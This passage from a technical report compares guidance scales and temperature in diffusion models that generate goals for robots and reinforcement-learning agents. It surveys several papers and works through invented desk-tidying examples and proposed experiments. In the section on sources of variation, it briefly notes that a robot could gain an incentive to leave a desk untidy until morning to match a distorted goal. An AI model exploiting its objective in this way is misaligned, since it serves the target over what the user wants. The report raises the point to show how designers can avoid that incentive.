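The same paper also tests a sampler that is closer to temperature. The network generates 100 candidate actions without guidance, and the robot arm takes the one in the most crowded region, which favours actions that are already likely. Whereas favouring distinctive actions stopped the robot from finishing its tasks in this kitchen, this sampler raised completion from 68% to 79% with one network and from 77% to 89% with a larger one. There were signs that the arm then repeated a smaller number of the people's task sequences, so the sampler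 did sharpen its behaviour.

### When more guidance helps

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite result. Its method, CFGRL, is for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. One network learns both the distribution of all recorded actions and the distribution of those that turned out at least as well as the average for the situation. Guidance then pushes the agent's actions from the first distribution towards the second and beyond it. The paper writes the guidance scale w as γ.

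The tilted policy provably earns at least as much reward as the recorded behaviour at any guidance scale of 0 or more, assuming perfect estimates and exact sampling. The proof doesn't establish that a higher scale always beats a lower one, and in the paper's experiments performance generally rose with the scale but sometimes fell past a certain point.

In the simplest version, each action is labelled either good or not good, so an ideal implicit classifier gives it a probability of 1 or 0. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power changes nothing, so the tilted distribution should be the same at every scale above zero. Frans and colleagues point this out and report that changing the scale still improved performance. The gain presumably comes from the network's softer estimates, or from the ways in which a guided sampler departs from the formula. In either case, the formula would not have predicted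 the effect of changing the scale.

A second version needs no reward and is closer to generated goals. It conditions on a state that the agent should reach, and plain conditional sampling (γ = 1) copies what recorded agents did on their way to such a state. At γ = 3, success rose from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% at moving a cube, judged from camera images. Other tests used guidance in both a high-level policy that set intermediate goals and a low-level policy that pursued them. In one of these, a humanoid's success in a medium maze rose from 23% to 64%. Success fell on a few tasks, such as a maze with teleporters (46% to 41%) and one of the two-level tests (75% to 57%).

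The two papers use the same formula, so the difference must come from what they condition on and what they count as success. Suppose that, at the junction, turning right reaches a certain goal 80% of the time and going straight reaches it 20% of the time, but people still go straight nine times in ten.

| γ | Turns right | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 31% | 38% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% |

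Guidance again makes the rare action common, which is appropriate here because the implicit classifier now estimates the chance of reaching the goal. But the agent no longer behaves like the people in the recordings. Frans and colleagues measure reward and success because they want the agent to outperform those people, whereas Pearce and colleagues want it to imitate them and so count the same departure from the recordings as an error. Pearce and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they note that a concurrent study, which conditioned on reward, skills and constraints, found guidance helpful.

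Someone who gives a text prompt for a goal could want either improvement or imitation. If they want a desk tidier than the ones people usually call tidy, guidance provides that improvement as long as the network has learned tidiness correctly. But any γ above 1 needs a justification if they want the robot to reproduce the range of desks that people find acceptable. Frans and colleagues don't measure how well any agent matched a distribution, so we can't tell from their success rates what happens in the second case.

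### Guidance that preserves variety

In October 2026, Ding, Liu and colleagues published *CFG-Policy*, which uses the guidance formula to keep an agent's behaviour broad. Training on a reward tends to concentrate a policy on whatever currently works, and the agent may then never discover anything better. Their remedy combines two policies at every denoising step:

combined estimate = (1 − w) · exploring policy + w · exploiting policy

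The exploring policy is trained beforehand to seek out unfamiliar states and then kept fixed, while the exploiting policy learns from the reward. The weight w is between 0 and 1, so the sampler blends the two policies without extrapolating past either. This corresponds to γ between 0 and 1 in this report's notation, with the exploring policy in the unprompted role. The mixture is used only to collect experience, and the exploiting policy acts alone in the final test.

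Ding and colleagues prove that entropy falls as w rises in the special case where the exploiting policy is the exploring policy raised to a power β above 1. The blend is then proportional to the exploring policy raised to the power 1 + w(β − 1). With β = 5 and w = 0.5, the power is 3, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1/3. Guidance and temperature coincide here only because the exploiting policy is assumed to be the exploring policy at a lower temperature, and policies trained separately on reward and novelty will rarely be related in this way.

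The proof also concerns the idealised blend of finished actions. The paper derives how far the sampler can drift from this blend, which depends on w(1 − w) times the squared difference between the two scores. Skreta and colleagues use the same difference to reweight guided samples, so the problem with tilting noisy samples persists at low scales, except at w = 0 and w = 1.

Adding the exploring policy improved two existing training methods on all five simulated bodies. The gains ranged from about 3% to 24%, except on one four-legged body, which had learned nothing before and now learned to move. In another experiment, a second policy was trained to steer a frozen, pretrained robot policy. This raised the success rate from 83% to 98% for picking up a bottle the right way round and from 44% to 58% for picking up two bottles, both over 64 test scenes.

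Mixing finished actions worked far worse. For the simulated cheetah, averaging the two policies' actions with 80% of the weight on the exploiting policy scored 4,078, compared with 11,166 for the exploiting policy alone. An average of two sensible actions can be a bad action, just as a mug placed halfway between two good positions can end up on the keyboard. Combining the estimates during denoising lets the sampler settle on one of the two actions.

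The best w varied substantially between tasks. Ding and colleagues built a controller that adjusts w during training. It beat fixed values of 0.8 and 0.98 on the cheetah task, but they concede that tuning w by hand for a particular task can still do better. Their results are scores and success rates, which support the idea that retaining variety helps learning but don't show how varied the behaviour was.

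### Systems that plan from generated video

UniPi applies guidance to the model that generates the plan. In *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2023) train a diffusion model to produce a video of a task being carried out, given a written instruction and a picture of the current scene. A second network infers which actions lead from each frame to the next, and the robot executes them. UniPi completed 59% of simulated block-placing tasks with familiar instructions and 60% with new ones, compared with 19% and 13% for the best competing method.

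The sampler uses the (1 + ω) form of the guidance rule, so γ = 1 + ω. The paper's main ablations, which remove one component at a time, do not vary ω. They test conditioning on the current scene, which raised success from 13% to 52%, then repeating that scene at every frame, and finally refining a coarse video into a detailed one, which brought success to 59%.

A sweep over guidance scales could be informative because the unprompted estimate omits both the instruction and the picture of the scene, so a single scale strengthens both. Strengthening the instruction resembles conditioning on a goal, as in CFGRL, while strengthening the scene resembles conditioning on an observation, which worked poorly in the kitchen experiments. A high scale might produce videos that carry out the instruction more definitely but also exaggerate the peculiarities of the particular table. Separate scales for the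 instruction and the scene would let a researcher tell these effects apart.

Du and colleagues also found that standard image metrics are a weak substitute for checking outcomes. Pretraining on internet video raised the share of generated videos that ended in success from 72.6% to 77.1%, as judged by a classifier applied to the last frame. CLIPScore barely changed, going from 24.43 to 24.54.

SuSIE, another robot system, uses an image-editing model to generate a still image of the next intermediate goal, and a separate policy moves the arm towards it. Like UniPi, it pursues one generated goal at a time, so when the generator produces varied goals, the robot's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next.

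TADPoLe needs no generated picture. Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, take an image of the simulated agent after each action, add noise to it and run a diffusion model on the result with and without the prompt. The first part of the agent's reward is

‖prompted noise estimate − unprompted noise estimate‖²

The first part of the reward is the squared size of the difference that guidance multiplies, on the reasoning that the prompt should change the estimate most when the picture already contains something relevant to it. The second part is higher when the prompt helps the network recover the noise that the program added.

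The first part would be misleading by itself. In the mug example, with noise of variance 1, the two estimates at a noisy position x are x/2 and x/5. Their squared difference, 0.09x², grows as the mug moves away from the place the prompt favours. The second part shrinks with distance in the same example, so the combination can still point the right way.

The agent maximises this reward rather than matching a distribution, and the weights on the reward's two parts (2,000 and 200) are not guidance scales. The method works reasonably well as a source of rewards, averaging 50.6% success across ten robot-arm tasks, against 25.0% for a reward based on CLIP. Luo and colleagues report that repeated training with the same prompt can produce different behaviour, which they regard as instability to be reduced. This variation doesn't measure the width of a goal, because it came from random noise during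 training and wasn't tied to the range of pictures that fit the prompt.

### An experiment that would answer the question

No published study appears to vary the guidance scale of a goal generator and measure the resulting distribution of the agent's outcomes. Pearce and colleagues measured the distribution of outcomes, but they applied guidance to the agent's actions instead of to a generated goal. UniPi applies guidance to the generated goal, but its main results are success rates at fixed settings.

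The experiment would not be very difficult. A researcher could simulate the desk and have a program read the final state (stacked, shelved, in the drawer or untidy) directly from the simulator, to avoid judging outcomes from pictures. The researcher would generate the goals with an open image generator that has no built-in guidance, at γ = 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 7.5, keeping the sampler and number of steps fixed. Sorting a thousand pictures at each scale into the four states would give the target shares with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

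Three agents would then be tested on each target. The simplest picks one of the pictures at random at the start of every attempt and tries to reproduce it. If it never failed, its outcomes would have the target's proportions, so any mismatch would come from failed attempts. The second trains on the mode-seeking KL, and the third always pursues the most common outcome. Going by the earlier calculations, the matching agent's behaviour should follow the guidance scale closely, while the maximiser's should stay the same until a different outcome becomes the most common and then switch abruptly.

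About 430 attempts per guidance scale would usually be enough to detect a fall in the drawer's share from 10% to 5%. RLZero's five runs per prompt are far too few for this. Very rare outcomes, such as an untidy desk under strong guidance, would need many more than 430.

The researcher should compare the agent's outcomes with three distributions. Comparing them with the pictures generated at the same guidance scale shows how well the agent matches its targets. Comparing them with the pictures generated at γ = 1 shows how much the guidance changed the goal. The third distribution would come from asking people which arrangements they accept and how often they would choose each one, much as Kapelyukh and colleagues asked volunteers about laying a table. An agent could match its pictures perfectly and still differ greatly from what people would choose.

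Running a second sampler at one of the guidance scales would test whether changing the software alone alters behaviour. To include temperature, the researcher could resample pictures from the γ = 1 batch, giving each state a total probability proportional to its share raised to the power 1/T and dividing that probability among the state's pictures. This sharpens the distribution of outcomes without changing the pictures, so temperature and guidance can be compared at equal entropy.

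A video version of the experiment could use RLZero, since its second and third steps accept clips from other sources. Sikchi and colleagues gave it 17 clips from YouTube and AI video generators, and GPT-4o preferred its imitations to those of a rival method in 80% of comparisons for the stick figure and all of them for a humanoid. A guided video model could therefore replace the small recurrent one. The researcher would have to avoid averaging the features of all the clips, because that would produce a single policy. Fitting one policy to each clip and choosing a policy at random would let differences between the clips affect the agent's behaviour.

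## What width the target should have

Before choosing a guidance scale or a temperature, a designer has to decide what the spread of the samples is supposed to represent.

### Four reasons why samples differ

Generated pictures of "a tidy desk" vary partly because the training pictures vary. If photographers like stacked books, the generator will often draw them, but that doesn't give a robot a reason to stack books.

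The pictures also differ when the generator can't determine what the prompt refers to. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues, 2024) separates prompts that fit several things from prompts about things the model hasn't learned. Someone who mistypes "fish" as "fis" may get a fish or a fist. A model trained only on ImageNet hasn't learned what Kishida Fumio, then Japan's prime minister, looks like, so its pictures of him are guesses. In both cases the user has one thing in mind, and the spread measures the generator's uncertainty about it.

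The spread might instead match the range of outcomes that the user would accept. Of the four, only this one is plainly a goal.

The rest is variation that the agent can't control, such as the light outside the window, but it can still distort a goal. Suppose that 90% of the pictures of tidy desks show daylight, compared with 60% of unprompted pictures, and that the robot works equally often by day and by night. The mode-seeking KL for lighting is then 0.51 nats at γ = 1 and 2.2 nats at γ = 3. If the robot can't choose its hours, this penalty is constant and does no harm. If it can, it has an incentive to leave the desk untidy until morning, and guidance at γ = 3 makes that incentive about five times as strong. The designer can avoid this by leaving lighting out of the definition of an outcome.

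A picture doesn't show which of these causes produced it, and neither does the size of the difference between two pictures. Franchi and colleagues point out that swapping the black and white stripes on a zebra changes the pixels a great deal without changing the meaning.

### Four cases

The table applies the tilted formula to four invented cases.

| What is counted | What the user wants | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 3 | γ = 7.5 |
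|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books in the drawer, for "a tidy desk" | Some | 9% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Empty desks, for "a clear desk" | All or none | 20% | 30% | 79% | 99.8% |
| Heads, for "a fair coin toss" | 50% | 55% | 50% | 31% | 7% |
| Men, for "an engineer" | Perhaps 50% | 71% | 80% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The drawer is a rare solution that the user would welcome. Raising γ makes it rarer, but lowering γ below 1 doesn't help, because untidy desks return and displace it. In real generators, the scale also affects picture quality. In tests on rare concepts, *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) found that scales of 1 and 2 produced poor-looking pictures that didn't fit the prompt, while scales of 9 and 10 produced distorted ones.

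"A clear desk" could mean a tidy desk (70% of the prompted pictures) or an empty one (30%), and the user means only one. In this example, the prompt makes a tidy desk twice as likely and an empty one six times as likely, so guidance at γ = 3 makes most of the desks empty. A temperature of 1/3 instead makes 93% of them tidy. The two settings favor opposite meanings, and neither uses any information about the user.

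Matching the spread is a poor response to this kind of uncertainty, as it was for the experimental subjects who matched their choices to the rewards. If 70% and 30% are the correct probabilities for the two readings of the user's request, a robot that follows each reading at those rates is right 58% of the time, while one that always follows the more likely reading is right 70% of the time.

Asking the user is better still. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a probability distribution over what the user might want and chooses the questions that should narrow it most. Given "an app icon for hiking", it shows pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails and asks which should be the main element. In a study with 128 people, participants rated the resulting images 19.8% closer to what they had intended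 than images from prompts they had refined by hand. In the desk example, one question would settle which of the two readings is meant.

In the coin-toss example, the goal is an even split between heads and tails. The example assumes that 60% of the coins in unprompted pictures show heads, so guidance favours tails. A temperature below 1 leaves an exact 50% unchanged but magnifies any error. At T = 1/3, 55% heads becomes 65%.

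Even without guidance, language models have trouble simulating biased coins. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 could usually recognise which of several biased coins had produced a set of results, but couldn't produce flips that matched a given bias. The researchers asked for 100 flips at each of 101 probabilities from 0 to 1. When the prompt gave only the probability of a one, the model's share of ones was off by an average of 25 percentage points. Stating both probabilities halved the error. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help across models.

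Their remedy gives the model a candidate flip and asks it only to accept or reject the flip, following the rules of rejection sampling. This cut the error from 20 points to 6, averaged over four phrasings. A designer can do better by picking heads or tails with an ordinary random number generator and then prompting for that side.

The engineers in this example reflect a common stereotype that the user may not want. Lowering γ helps a little, but even γ = 0 only reaches the unprompted share, which is 60% men here. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of guidance on real generators. On FLUX.2, guidance strengthened the majority in 96.2% of their tests with occupations where most workers are men, but in only 39.6% of those where most are women. They attribute the asymmetry to the unprompted distribution, which leans towards women. Guidance increased the share of women in an occupation's pictures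 only if women already made up more than about 63% of them.

Kim and colleagues therefore adjust the unprompted side of the formula separately for each prompt. This reduced the variation in the share of women across guidance scales from 15.9 to 8.4 percentage points, with almost no change in CLIPScore. The adjustment keeps the shares near those of the unguided model, which may themselves be wrong. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared 8,000 pictures from four generations of Stable Diffusion with US employment figures and found women underrepresented by 20 to 46 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

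The spread of a model's outputs doesn't reliably match the spread of its training data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), women made up 15% of the chief executives in the training pictures and between 1.4% and 18.5% of those in the generated pictures, depending on the wording of the prompt.

A single prompt can combine all these cases. For "an engineer at a tidy desk", a scale high enough to remove the untidy desks would also make nearly all the engineers men. Because γ applies to everything the prompt affects, no value of γ can correct one kind of spread without changing the others.

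### Calibration and sharpness in forecasting

Weather forecasters also have to decide how wide a distribution should be, and their principle is calibration. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, calls a forecasting method calibrated if events "declared to have probability p occur with relative frequency p". When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70% of them.

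Calibration alone doesn't settle how wide the target should be, because a wide forecast and a narrow one can both be calibrated. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives an example in which nature draws a number μ each day from N(0, 1) and then draws the weather from N(μ, 1). An expert who knows μ forecasts N(μ, 1). A "climatological" forecaster always forecasts the long-run distribution, N(0, 2). Both pass the usual calibration test, since the weather falls below each forecast's 10% mark on a tenth of the days. The expert's forecast is more useful because it has half the variance.

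Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. A forecaster who knew μ and forecast N(μ, 0.4) would be sharper than the expert, but the weather would fall inside the forecast's 90% interval on only 70% of days.

The guidance scale fits this scheme quite well if we treat the generator as forecasting what a real picture with a given caption will show. At γ = 0 it is the climatological forecaster, which is right on average but ignores the caption. At γ = 1 a perfectly trained generator is the expert. Above 1 it usually becomes sharper but loses its calibration. At γ = 3, the mug's tilted distribution has a variance of 0.4, while the prompted pictures have a variance of 1, which matches the overconfident forecast above.

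### What counts as an observed outcome?

A weather forecast can be checked against the weather, which doesn't depend on the forecast. A goal has no such independent check, and the agent's own results can't provide one because the agent acts to match the target. A robot that perfectly matched the target at γ = 7.5 would shelve the books 65% of the time, as the target specifies, but it could match a target of 5% equally well.

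Real captioned pictures don't depend on the agent. Using them as the outcomes gives γ = 1, or slightly more if the generator is imperfect, but the goal is then to reproduce what people photograph and how they caption it, including their stereotypes.

The remaining candidate is people's judgements, which the target could match in several ways. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses distinctions from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which concerns how language models should handle disagreement. Overton pluralism means covering the whole range of reasonable answers. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 50% of residents want many more car-free streets, 30% want them with exemptions and 20% want no change, Overton pluralism requires only that all three views appear, while distributional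 pluralism requires them to appear 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

Asking a user which desk arrangements they accept gives a range but no frequencies. A matching agent needs frequencies, so the designer has to add them. The designer could keep the generator's proportions among the accepted arrangements, make those arrangements equally likely, or ask how often the user would like each one. Asking is the most faithful option, but many users will have no opinion about how often, for example, their books should go in the drawer.

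Wu and Bodhwani also show why the designer must decide whose judgements count. In their example, one group chooses an option 80% of the time, another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time, and a model reverses these figures. The model matches the overall rate of 50% but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. A robot placing mugs could make the same error with left-handed and right-handed people. Gneiting and colleagues discuss a similar problem in forecasting, in which a forecaster who gives each day's work to one of three biased students, chosen at random, comes very close to passing the usual calibration test.

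### Choosing a scale

Keeping γ = 1 gives the target a definite meaning, p(x|c), as far as the network has learned it, but plain samples can be too poor to use. Protein design is an extreme example. In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) studied two protein generators that people normally run with reduced noise or a temperature of 0.7, because this makes more of the designs physically plausible. Raising the setting to 1 restored variety, but 74% of one generator's designs and 97% of the other's failed the plausibility checks.

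For pictures, the best guidance scale depends on the measure. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) ran the image generator MeanFlow at many scales. FID improved steadily as the scale approached 1, while PickScore, which predicts human preferences, improved as the scale rose. Even generators with a low FID produced visibly distorted faces, so a set of pictures can statistically resemble real ones while many of the individual pictures are unusable as goals.

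Another option is to use guidance and accept the bias. This is reasonable when the agent needs only one goal picture, or when guidance mostly narrows features that the user doesn't care about. It doesn't settle which scale to use, though. *Improved Mean Flows* (2025) reports that the best scale changes with the length of training and the number of sampling steps, even for the same model, so nobody can fix it in advance.

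Some researchers choose the scale by human preference. Papalampidi, Wiles and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback*, try several scales at every denoising step and keep the one that gets the best score from small networks trained to estimate realism, fit to the prompt or human preference. Trying more scales takes little extra compute, because the sampler only recombines two predictions it already has. Human raters preferred the results to those of Google's Imagen 3 at its default settings in up to 53.8% of general comparisons, and in 55.5% where the picture had to contain legible text. *Prompt-aware classifier free guidance for diffusion models* (2025) trains a small predictor to pick a scale for each prompt.

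These methods show that the best scale depends on the prompt, but they optimise for the best single picture. Papalampidi and colleagues' sampler maximises a score at every step, which is close to what distribution matching was meant to avoid. Preference votes have the same limitation. In Hur and colleagues' blind comparison of two generators that work without guidance, each of the 20 participants saw one picture from each generator at a time. Someone judging pairs this way can't notice that a generator never puts the books in the drawer.

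Votes may also overrate high guidance scales. In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), people chose their favourites from six pictures made from the same prompt, and they tended to pick the most distinctive picture over the one that fitted the prompt best. Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes prompted pictures from unprompted ones, so raising the scale could win votes while moving the goal away from what the user asked for.

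### Controlling the width elsewhere

A designer can also leave the guidance scale at a value that gives well-formed pictures and control variety another way, such as with a sampler that restores diversity. Most of these samplers don't control the proportions, however.

Varied prompts give more control, because the designer can mix them in any proportion. Where the arrangements are hard to describe, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *DreamDistribution*, learn the prompts from example pictures, typically 5 to 20. They fit a bell curve to the encodings of 32 learned prompts and draw a new encoding for every picture. Multiplying the curve's variance by 0 gives very similar pictures and multiplying it by 2 gives very different ones. (They call this factor γ, but it has nothing to do with guidance.)

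Their method for combining two sets of examples is less suitable for goals. It averages the encodings, so combining Chinese paintings with Van Goghs gives pictures in a mixed style. A designer who wants the books on the shelf half the time and in the drawer half the time needs two separate batches, because an average of the two might show books hanging out of a drawer.

Filtering removes bad outcomes directly. If a person or program discards every untidy desk from the plain samples, the stack, shelf and drawer keep their relative proportions and end up with 56%, 33% and 11%. Keeping the best of several pictures can change those proportions. Papalampidi and colleagues raised a measure of fit to the prompt from 42.9 to 48.6 by keeping the best of four, but if the scoring network gave shelves the highest scores, the same method would raise the shelf's share from 30% to 76%. A filter for goals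 should therefore only accept or reject samples rather than rank them.

Smith and colleagues retrain the generator to meet stated proportions. Among all distributions with the required averages, they look for the one closest to the original in KL divergence, and it has the form

new(x) ∝ original(x) · exp(α · h(x))

where h(x) records the feature in question and α is a number that the method solves for. To raise the drawer from 10% to 25%, the formula triples the weight of every drawer picture and rescales. The stack falls to 42%, the shelf to 25% and the untidy desk to 8%, so their relative proportions don't change. Guidance has no such restraint.

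In practice the method is approximate. The researchers tried to get equal shares of six animals from a generator whose "wildlife" pictures were about 36% lions and less than 7% foxes and wolves combined. The total variation distance from equality, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in share, fell from 0.31 to 0.10, but about 8% of the new pictures showed animals outside the category and some blended several animals. *Calibrating Generative Models to Feature Distributions with MMD Finetuning* (Diamant and Trippe, 2026) presents a later method for designers who have examples instead of stated proportions, which matches the features of a target set. With 174 known antibiotics as the target, it brought the generated molecules closer to them and increased the share that were chemically valid, whereas ordinary retraining on the same set reduced that share.

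Mixing in a broader distribution protects against a target that is much too narrow. If a tenth of the target consists of plain samples, a robot that follows the plain distribution has a mode-seeking KL of at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, however narrow the other nine tenths are. Without the mixture, the penalty for the mug under a deterministic sampler at γ = 7.5 was about 4,100 nats. The mixture also brings back a tenth of the untidy desks, unless the designer filters the plain samples first.

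### A worked selection

A designer who still wants to choose a single guidance scale can start by asking a few people to list the arrangements they would accept. They do this before seeing any pictures, so that the generated pictures don't limit their answers. The designer then generates pictures at several scales, pools them and asks the same people which are acceptable. An unacceptable picture counts as a false inclusion. An acceptable arrangement missing from one scale's batch counts as an omission, even if it appeared only at another scale.

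In this example, people accept the stack, the shelf and the drawer and reject the untidy desk. The table gives the expected number of each error in a batch of 20 pictures, calculated from the tilted shares rather than real counts. The last three columns give the weighted total of the errors, with the less serious error given a weight of 1.

| γ | Untidy pictures | Missing arrangements | Equal costs | Omission costs 10 | Untidy picture costs 100 |
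|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 0.17 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 626 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.12 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 1.8 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 7.5 | almost 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 7.3 | 0.73 |

If missing an arrangement is as bad as including an untidy desk, γ = 3 is the best of these scales, though γ = 2 is nearly as good. If missing an arrangement is ten times as bad, γ = 2 is best. If including an untidy desk is a hundred times as bad, γ = 5 is best. Plain sampling beats γ = 2 only if missing an arrangement is at least about 39 times as bad as including an untidy desk. Neither γ = 0.5 nor γ = 7.5 is best under any weighting of the two errors, because another scale in the table does at least as well on both, or so nearly as well on one that the difference hardly matters.

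 The exception is a designer who would accept about 10,000 omissions to avoid one untidy picture, for whom 7.5 beats 5.

People can't measure such small risks from a few hundred pictures. At γ = 3, a batch of 300 would contain an untidy desk only about one time in nine. Showing that the rate is below 0.04% would take about 7,500 pictures with no untidy desks. A designer who cares mainly about avoiding untidy desks therefore has to rely on the formula, which real samplers don't follow, or inspect every picture.

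If someone inspects every picture anyway, filtering plain samples works better than any guidance scale in the table. About 22 plain pictures yield 20 acceptable ones. Those 20 include no untidy desks and lack 0.10 arrangements on average, fewer than at any guidance scale. Even if the filter lets through one in twenty untidy desks, the batch contains 0.11 untidy pictures on average, slightly fewer than at γ = 2. The comparison assumes that the plain pictures are well formed and that the inspector can tell the arrangements apart, which is doubtful for books in a closed drawer.

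Counting omissions also ignores how often each goal appears, and a matching agent copies those proportions. If the user wants the stack 40% of the time, the shelf 40% and the drawer 20%, the total variation distance from these shares is 0.20 at γ = 1, about 0.14 at γ = 2 and γ = 3, and 0.25 at γ = 7.5. Filtered plain samples have a distance of 0.16, slightly worse than moderate guidance.

The sorting and reweighting suggested for closed generators solves this too. Out of 100 plain pictures, the designer would expect 50 stacks, 30 shelves, 10 drawers and 10 untidy desks. Keeping 20 stacks, 20 shelves and all 10 drawers gives exactly the wanted shares but discards half the pictures. The designer then needs guidance only to make the pictures good enough to use, and the lowest scale that does so is the least likely to remove an arrangement altogether.
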